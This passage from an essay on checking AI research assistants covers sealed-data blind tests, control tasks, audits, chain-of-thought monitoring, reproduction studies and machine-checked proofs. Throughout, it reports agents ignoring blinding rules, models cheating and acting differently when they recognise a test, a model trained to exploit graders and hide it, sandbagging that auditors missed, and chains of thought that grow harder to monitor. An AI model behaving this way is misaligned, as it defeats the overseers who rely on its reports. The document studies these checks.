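|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125.0 ± 0.25 | 4 | −0.69 | 7.5 | 6.81 |
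| 125.0 ± 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 125.0 ± 1.0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 125.0 ± 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.39 | −0.375 | 1.01 |

The penalty is lowest when the reported uncertainty equals the actual error of 1 GeV. A program can't determine its error in a particular world, but the same holds on average. If its errors have a standard deviation of s and no bias, the average penalty is ln(σ / σ_ref) + ½(s²/σ² − 1), which is smallest at σ = s. Overstating or understating the uncertainty therefore raises the average penalty. A program that recites 125.0 ± 0.5 in a world where the mass is 115 has a pull of 20 and a penalty of 199.5.

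The team averages the penalties over all the worlds and adds another if the errors tend to be in the same direction, because a small bias is hard to distinguish from noise in any one world. It also adds smaller penalties for other faults, such as a statistical model that fits the data badly. The team then converts the total into a score, e^(−2Δ), and reports it as a percentage of the expert analysis's score. A program with correctly estimated uncertainties twice as large as the experts' would get about 25%. The expert analysis would be equally imprecise with only a quarter of the data.

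Novák and colleagues tested their scoring with deliberately faulty programs. On the Higgs mass task, a program that reported a memorised value scored less than 1%, one that skipped the detector calibration scored 4%, and one that understated every uncertainty scored 34%. But a program for another task scored 69% even though it counted a fifth of the particles that had failed an identification test as having passed. The false entries produced large pulls in the corrections they affected, so anyone who looked at the detailed results could find them, but nobody could tell from the overall score alone that the program had fabricated data.

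### What the agents scored

The team tested eleven models on four tasks. Two were measurements of the Higgs boson, and two were calibrations of how the detector measures electrons, muons and jets. Each model attempted each task nine times. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, averaging 60% of the expert score across the four tasks. GPT 6 Astra averaged 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 31%. No model with publicly available weights exceeded 10%.

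Scores varied widely around the averages. Three sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 with the same instructions scored between 8% and 89% on the Higgs mass task. A physicist who ran the agent once would not know which of these analyses she had. The leading models did not score higher when given an expert's step-by-step plan or when set to the highest level of reasoning effort, which doubled the cost of a session to $69. Since the same model can produce an excellent analysis and a useless one, its average score doesn't reliably show how good any particular program is. It makes more sense to test the program itself, and the team will score outsiders' programs on its sealed worlds on request.

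The most common fault was overconfidence. The agents' uncertainties were often as small as the experts', but their results differed from the true answers by more than those uncertainties allowed. A reader who saw only one result and its error bar could not notice this. The team could measure the overconfidence because they had the true answers for many worlds. Some poor analyses were also detectable without the true answers, because their models did not fit the data.

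Six sessions beat the experts, all of them Gemini 4 Argon's on the jet calibration task, which helped raise its overall average. Their corrections were about as close to the truth as the experts', but their uncertainties were about half as large. This is less impressive than it sounds because the experts' uncertainties mostly covered doubts about how to model jets, and the sealed worlds did not vary that part of the simulation. The test therefore penalised the experts for guarding against a problem it left out. On real collisions, where nobody knows whether the simulation of jets is right, the smaller uncertainties might be too small.

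### Telling an agent not to look

Several of the same physicists had earlier tried a different kind of blinding. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents written procedures and a short request, such as to measure the rate at which Higgs bosons decay into pairs of taus. In about ten hours, the agents planned the whole analysis, ran it on archived data from CERN experiments and wrote it up.

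The procedures copy the way large collaborations unblind a result. The agents first develop the analysis on simulated data. Once AI reviewers approve it, the agents apply it to a random 10% of the data in the signal region and draft a report. The system then stops and gives a person a summary and a seven-item checklist. That person can approve the analysis, ask for changes or end it. The agents analyse all of the data only after the person approves.

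The agents have a standing instruction not to access the data in the signal region until the 10% step. But they know from the first request where the data are, so the blinding works only if they obey. Moreno and colleagues found that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. For example, agents kept setting fixed font sizes in plots after being told not to. An agent could overlook the rule about the signal region in the same way, and a single early look at the data could influence every later choice. The system's log might show that this had happened, but the agents would have to start again to undo it.

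HEP-Ex-Bench blinds agents by withholding the data. The sealed worlds are not on the machine where the agent works, so the blinding doesn't depend on the agent obeying instructions. The barrier still needs testing, so Novák and colleagues wrote ten hostile programs that tried, among other things, to read the true values, open a network connection or write files where they shouldn't. Physicists could protect a real analysis in the same way, by giving the agent only the data outside the signal region and using another machine to run its frozen program on the rest.

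Withholding data does not hide an answer that is already in the literature. Moreno and colleagues compared nine of their agents' numbers with published values, and eight agreed to within two standard deviations, but the agents could have looked those values up. Some of the agreement also came from wide uncertainties. The agents' value for the strength of the strong force, 0.106 ± 0.020, counted as agreeing even though it was about 10% below the accepted 0.118. The ninth number, a property of the Z boson called its width, was 3.4 standard deviations too low, which is at least a sign that the agents were not simply copying the accepted answer.

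### What went wrong after unblinding

The most instructive error was in the Higgs measurement. The agents reported the signal as a multiple of the rate that accepted theory predicts, so the expected answer was 1. Their first fit to the unblinded data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. They then found that they had assigned an arbitrary 35% uncertainty to the background from top quarks instead of using their own earlier measurement of it from a control region. Using that measurement changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13.

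The correction was good, and Moreno and colleagues disclose it. But the agent made it after seeing a result that was too low, and the correction moved the result closer to the expected value. Nobody can tell whether the agent would have found the mistake if the first fit had given 1.0. This is the stopping bias that blinding is supposed to prevent, and neither the AI reviewers nor the checklist had caught the mistake in time. The correction hardly matters to the physics in this case, because the uncertainty is so large that both results are compatible with both 1 and 0.

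Blinding would not have caught some of the other errors. The agents had miscoded a test of how well the model fits the data, so every fit looked almost perfect, with a p-value of about 0.99. The standard test gave 0.065, which is only just acceptable. In another analysis, the first draft included the claim that the data ruled out the usual simulations of jets "at high significance". The AI reviewers traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties and had it removed. Moreno and colleagues say that the agents typically identify problems in their own work correctly but then put off fixing them.

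### Penadés's unpublished answer

Few fields outside particle physics can simulate a whole experiment well enough to test an assistant on artificial data whose answer is hidden from it. But scientists often know results they haven't published yet, and can ask an assistant to work them out. José Penadés's question to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist was a test of this kind.

Penadés's team at Imperial College London studies cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that parasitize the viruses that infect bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Imperial's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that cf-PICIs can build a virus's head but not its tail, which they need to infect a cell. Yet they are found in more than 200 species of bacteria. The team had found in experiments that cf-PICIs take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different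 species. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first of five.

*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* explains that the researchers chose a question they had already answered because validating a new hypothesis can take decades. Penadés was so surprised by the result that he asked Google whether it had had access to his computer. Google DeepMind reports that it had not.

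People disagree about how blind the test was. In 2023 the team had published a paper on how these elements take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist was given that paper. At the time, the researchers thought that an element could take a tail only from a virus infecting the same cell. They later discovered, but had not published, that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés himself has said that everything was already in print in separate pieces, and that the system put them together. Co-Scientist may have found the answer partly because it missed the limitation that had held the researchers back.

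Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, say the system had only minimal background information. That seems an understatement if the background included the 2023 paper. Co-Scientist could not have copied the answer, but it started one step away from it. The result is decent evidence that the system can usefully combine published findings, and much weaker evidence that it can make a discovery when the published work is further from the answer.

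The test also covered only one question. One success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above about 2.5%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis because he already knew it. Someone who didn't would have had five candidates to test in the laboratory. An earlier version of the paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), includes the system's review of a different explanation for the same puzzle, in which tiny bubbles shed by bacteria help to carry the elements between species. The system found several observations in favour of that explanation too.

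### First Proof

A group of mathematicians has set up a regular test of AI systems using problems with unpublished answers. For *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), they contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. They posted the problems in February 2026 with the solutions encrypted, let anyone try them for about a week, and then released the decryption key. Google DeepMind's Aletheia did best, solving six. The group did not check whether people had helped the AI systems, and it did not grade the answers.

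Even experts who tried to choose unpublished problems chose some whose answers were already partly public. One contributor had a rough sketch of his proof on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as though it were a complete proof. Another problem was a close variant of a theorem its contributor had published in 2024. The best AI solution to a third problem was better than the contributor's own, but she then searched the literature and found the AI solution's main idea in an existing paper.

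*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which was much stricter. The organisers first gave the candidate problems to several AI models, whose companies agreed not to keep the data. They dropped two problems because the models' searches showed that the answers followed quickly from published work. They then ran four AI systems themselves, allowing 24 hours for ten problems and no human help. About 30 mathematicians refereed the solutions, which were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger so that nobody knew which system had written which. This second form of blinding matters because a referee who expects one company's model to be better may read its proofs more kindly.

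For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that needed at most minor revisions. One proof took a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem in geometry. Even after the screening, the systems did best when a similar result had already been published. Three of them solved one problem by adapting a proof its contributor had already published, and several solutions reused his terms and labels, sometimes line by line, without citing him.

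Grading was still difficult with the answer hidden. According to the referees, the AI proofs often covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed through the hardest one, citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the step. Matthew Schwartz had found much the same in his physics draft. Somebody who understands the subject has to read the proof, because a quick comparison with the known solution may not expose such a gap, especially when the AI takes a different route.

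### The cost of a hidden answer

All of these tests take expert time. Abouzaid and colleagues needed contributors, about 30 referees and a two-day meeting to grade 39 solutions. Suitable problems are also scarce, since a typical mathematician comes up with and solves only a few a year, and nobody can reuse a problem once its solution is public. Sealed worlds last longer, because the team can keep them secret and run any number of programs on them. But experts must choose each task, write a reference analysis for it, and decide what should vary between worlds and by how much.

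Those decisions also limit what the test can find. The sealed worlds all come from the simulation of a single detector, CMS, and they differ only in ways that Novák and colleagues thought of. The team also plans to vary the simulation of the collisions by using other event generators, which would close the gap that made the six winning sessions look better than they were. The test still cannot include an unnoticed fault in the real detector or a particle that nobody has imagined. An analysis could recover every injected Higgs boson and still mistake one of these for background.

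Sealed worlds also suit only work in which the agent delivers a program that people can rerun without it and every dataset has a correct answer. Many analyses in particle physics and genetics meet these conditions, but a historical study or a decision about which experiment to do next does not. The format may also affect how agents work. An agent has a reason to make its analysis general if its program has to work on other data. When a scientist asks for one number from one dataset, the same agent may take more shortcuts, and its score on the sealed worlds would not show them.

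## Which other checks carry over to AI research assistants?

Blind tests need an answer that somebody knows and the assistant doesn't, and much scientific work has no such answer. Scientists then have to rely on the other checks that physicists, geneticists and radiologists use. Each of those checks worked because a particular condition held. Testing GN2 on control jets, for example, works because GN2 cannot tell a control jet from any other, whereas an assistant may recognise that it is being tested.

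### Known answers mixed into real work

Scientists can check an assistant by mixing tasks whose answers they already know, the equivalent of control samples, with tasks whose answers they don't. A laboratory that wants 1,000 datasets analysed could slip in 100 of its own, some with an effect of known size and some with none. The LUX physicists' colleagues did much the same when they salted the data with fake signals.

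Suppose the assistant gets all 100 right. If its true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

An assistant with an error rate above about 3% would pass all 100 tasks less than one time in 20, so the laboratory can put the rate below 3% with 95% confidence. If an assistant passes all n tasks, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure. A single failure in 100 tasks raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%.

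The tasks also have to be different enough to count as separate tests. If the 100 tasks are variations on ten templates, and the assistant gets either all or none of the tasks from each template right, the laboratory has in effect run ten tests and the bound is 26%.

The bigger problem is that control tasks may be easier than the real work. Suppose four-fifths of the real tasks are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and the rest are hard, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is then 4.8%, but the laboratory may never find out:

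| Control tasks | Error rate on them | Chance of passing all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the real work | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Routine tasks only | 1% | 37% |
| Same mix, but the assistant recognises them and takes more care | 0.1% | 90% |

In the last two rows, the laboratory would often conclude that the error rate is below 3%. Easy controls are hard to avoid, because questions with known answers tend to be the ones people could already solve. Geneticists had this problem with their reference genomes, which at first covered mostly the DNA that is easy to read.

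There is some evidence that a model's behaviour also depends on whether it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who posts as peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% without the statement and 53% with it). These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on one task. If they hold more widely, control tasks that look like tests could make shortcuts seem about five times rarer than they are.

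A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it does in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its score in opposite directions. A laboratory therefore can't assume that errors in its controls always make a model look better.

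AI companies don't always measure how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic found that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

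Laboratories can make control tasks harder to spot by planting known effects in real data and keeping the usual file names and formats. They can then test whether another model can pick out the controls better than chance. If it can, the assistant may also be able to recognise them, as the contestants' classifiers in "Flavours of Physics" could. Even if it can't, a more capable assistant might.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

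Companies test assistants mostly on tasks that a program can grade, such as a maths problem with a definite answer. Deciding which hypothesis deserves another month's work can't be graded that way. Moving from one kind of task to the other is a domain shift, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*).

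OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. The research organisation Epoch AI tried the same model on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) later tested newer versions of both, along with four other models, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A scientist who saw only the 98% would badly overestimate the model's work at Epoch, although subtracting one percentage from the other would be meaningless because the tasks and the scales both differ.

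*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides the most direct evidence about research. The scientists who had set the questions gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, much like the scientists' own first ideas, but within ten hours they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 budget for model use unspent. The team found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent data, so the fault was mostly poor judgement, which a check for misconduct would miss.

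The agents also had an AI reviewer that read only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the scientists raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewer looks good at catching bad papers, but its usefulness as a filter also depends on whether it would accept good ones, which is unknown.

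Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and companies have since released stronger models than the ones in the study. AI has also solved mathematics problems, some of which had been open for decades, but these successes don't settle the matter either way because people can check a proof.

Radiologists deal with domain shift by testing the model at their own hospital. A scientist can similarly test an assistant on her own unpublished results, as Penadés did. Grading an open-ended attempt properly takes days, so she will have only a few tests and should learn as much as possible from each. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends releasing the logs and recording every human intervention. In the study of the two papers, people intervened three times, once to give the agents an extra 24 hours.

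### Can auditors find what a language model is hiding?

Post-mortems of X-ray models worked best when researchers had a specific suspicion and could test it by editing an image. A language model may have a tendency that appears only in certain conversations, and its answers to questions about that tendency may be false.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could uncover such a tendency anyway. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found it by searching the training data, examining features inside the network and provoking the model in conversation. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model,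 did not find it.

This was a better test than judging whether a saliency map seems sensible, because the organisers knew the right answer. But the exercise used only one model, so it could not show how often auditors would report a problem in a model that had none.

Later exercises had mixed results. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues gave the same problem to an AI agent. Single investigations succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42%. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models deliberately did worse on tests than they could have, and the auditors could not reliably tell them from the others.

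Like the team that failed, a scientist who subscribes to a commercial assistant has no access to the weights or the training data, so she depends on the company's own audits. OpenAI uses audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that each method has limits. Even a perfect audit would describe only the model's general tendencies. Evidence that an assistant leans towards results its user would like is a good reason to check its paper, but it doesn't show whether the number in the paper is wrong.

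### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can read it for signs of trouble. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. That includes catching ordinary mistakes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring the chain of thought but warned that the method is imperfect and may not last.

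Reading a model's chain of thought works as a check only if the model does its important thinking there and doesn't shape the text to suit whoever is reading. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) is encouraging about the second condition.

Both conditions now look weaker. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better also solve problems better without writing out their reasoning, and that some kinds of later training can give models more control over what they write. These are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the team expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. The UK institute has tracked such properties in its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends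 in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

A scientist can still learn a lot from a chain of thought that reveals a fault. If the assistant wrote that it was using a tenth of the data to save time, she knows where to look. She learns much less from finding nothing suspicious, and will probably learn even less from it in the future. The code is firmer evidence because people can run it themselves and see what it does.

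### Reproducing results with and without AI

Independent checking works when the checker is competent and doesn't share the author's mistakes. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and AI do this checking in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results from leading social science journals, find coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as a helper, and some left most of the work to ChatGPT.

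The teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, the assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer and found fewer errors of every kind. This was a randomised test of people and a tool together, like the Swedish mammography trial.

A failed reproduction by an AI-led team is only weak evidence that a paper is faulty. Suppose that 94 of 100 papers are reproducible, as the human teams' results suggest, and that AI-led teams reproduce 37 of those and none of the other six. They then fail on 63 papers, only six of which are faulty, so a failure raises the chance of a problem from 6% to about 10%. A success is much stronger evidence that a paper is reproducible, because a faulty paper's numbers should rarely be reproduced by accident. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AI could be useful on its own where there are too many papers for people to check.

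The researchers consider 37% a lower bound on what AI can do, and current agents would probably do much better. The result for the assisted teams may hold for longer. ChatGPT gave these teams no measurable advantage, and they found significantly fewer major coding errors than the teams without it. This may be because people search code less carefully when an assistant has already been through it, but the experiment was not designed to show this.

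### Does the paper match its code?

Rerunning an analysis shows whether the code produces the reported number, but not whether the code does what the paper describes. peralice encountered this problem with Fable 5.2, which described some of its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. Its descriptions were so convincing that some correct accusations of cheating at first looked like errors by the automated grader.

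Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, present a program called ReAgent that checks for both problems. It works in four steps:

1. It lists the paper's claims, including the methods, datasets, settings and results.
2. It finds the code that corresponds to each claim and looks for differences.
3. It runs the experiments. It may repair a file path or a software setting, but it may not change the method.
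4. It reports whether each result matched, differed or could not be tested, and keeps the evidence.

To test ReAgent, the team took 188 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated research system, each with a report on its findings. For 92 of them, nobody could carry out a proper check, mostly because the data or the trained models were unavailable. The researchers went through the other 96 themselves, with Claude models suggesting possible faults, and got these results:

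| | Code matches the report | Code differs from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reported numbers reproduced | 25 | 8 |
| Reported numbers not reproduced | 43 | 20 |

The eight projects at the top right would pass any check that only reran the code. One report in the collection credited an improvement to one statistical technique when the code had used another. The most common faults were a method that differed substantially from the description (10 projects) and test data or answers that leaked into training (7). The 43 at the bottom left may still be correct. In one project, the file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only part of the experiment.

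ReAgent's own judgements were useful but far from reliable. Judging from the published percentages, it flagged 39 of the 96 projects for differences between code and report, was right about 23 of them, and missed another five that had such differences. An older auditing method, adapted from Luo and colleagues, missed none, but only because it flagged 94 projects. Across both kinds of check, ReAgent agreed with the researchers on 71% of projects.

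All the projects came from a single system, so the rates may differ for other systems. A paper can also match its code and still be wrong. If an assistant assumes that a drug caused an improvement that would have happened anyway, and states that assumption in both the code and the paper, ReAgent will not flag the error.

### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author by writing the theorem and proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. It applies the same rules even if the proof came from an opaque model whose search nobody can reconstruct, or one biased toward pleasing its user. Readers can run the check on their own computers, and if they distrust the kernel, they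 can use one that somebody else wrote.

AI systems have now produced such proofs of major theorems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

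determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc.

The determinant and the permanent look almost the same, and for an n × n grid both are sums of n! products, which is over three million for n = 10. Shortcuts can compute the determinant in about n³ steps. According to the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no fixed power of n is enough additions and multiplications for every n. Both proofs have Lean versions.

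People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one in the announcement. Lean's kernel can't do this, because it checks only the formal proof, not whether the formal statement matches what people meant. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a statement that is true of Lean's subtraction but false of ordinary subtraction. For VP ≠ VNP, a reader would want to confirm that the permanent and the length of a calculation are defined in the usual way. If the definition of length didn't let a calculation reuse its intermediate results, the theorem would be weaker. Lean can also list the assumptions a proof relies on, and the reader should check that the proof hasn't added any of its own. A theorem that rests on contradictory assumptions is worthless, because anything can be proved from them.

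Checking the statement and its definitions is far less work than reading the proof, since they are usually much shorter. A Lean proof also can't contain the kind of gap that the *First Proof* referees had to look for.

Few scientific claims can be settled this way. Lean could have confirmed every consequence of the misapplied formula in Matthew Schwartz's draft without revealing that the formula was the wrong one to use. Where no proof is possible, Ding and colleagues look for another check outside the model, such as a laboratory experiment, though an experiment is only as reliable as its measurements. The team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of new compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether the lab had identified them correctly. Relying on the model to judge results is worse. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell the chemistry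 agent's correct results from its flawed ones.

### Which conditions hold

The verdicts below apply to assistants as of late 2026. The verdict on reading a model's reasoning is the most likely to get worse.

| Practice | Condition that made it work | Verdict for an AI research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Blind tests | The answer stays hidden until the method is fixed | Works for programs that people can rerun on sealed data, and occasionally for unpublished results |
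| Control samples | Controls resemble the real cases, and the model can't recognise them | Works for repeated, similar tasks if people disguise the controls well; the 3% bound fails otherwise |
| Tests for domain shift | Somebody can score the model in the new setting | Weak for open-ended work, where each score costs days of expert time |
| Post-mortems | Researchers can experiment on the model and examine its insides | Mostly possible only for the developer; reveals tendencies, not whether a given result is right |
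| Reading the reasoning | The model thinks in the text and doesn't shape it for readers | Useful for finding faults, but a clean record is weak evidence |
| Randomised trials | The same use recurs, and people can measure the outcome | Works for a defined use of one version; can't vouch for a one-off result |
| Independent reproduction | The checker is competent and doesn't share the author's mistakes | Works well when people do it; an AI checker's failure to reproduce a result means little |
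| Comparing paper and code | The code, data and trained models are available | Works where they are, but can't show that the method was a good one |
| Machine-checked proof | People can state the claim exactly in a formal language | Works fully once people have checked the statement, but covers few claims outside mathematics |
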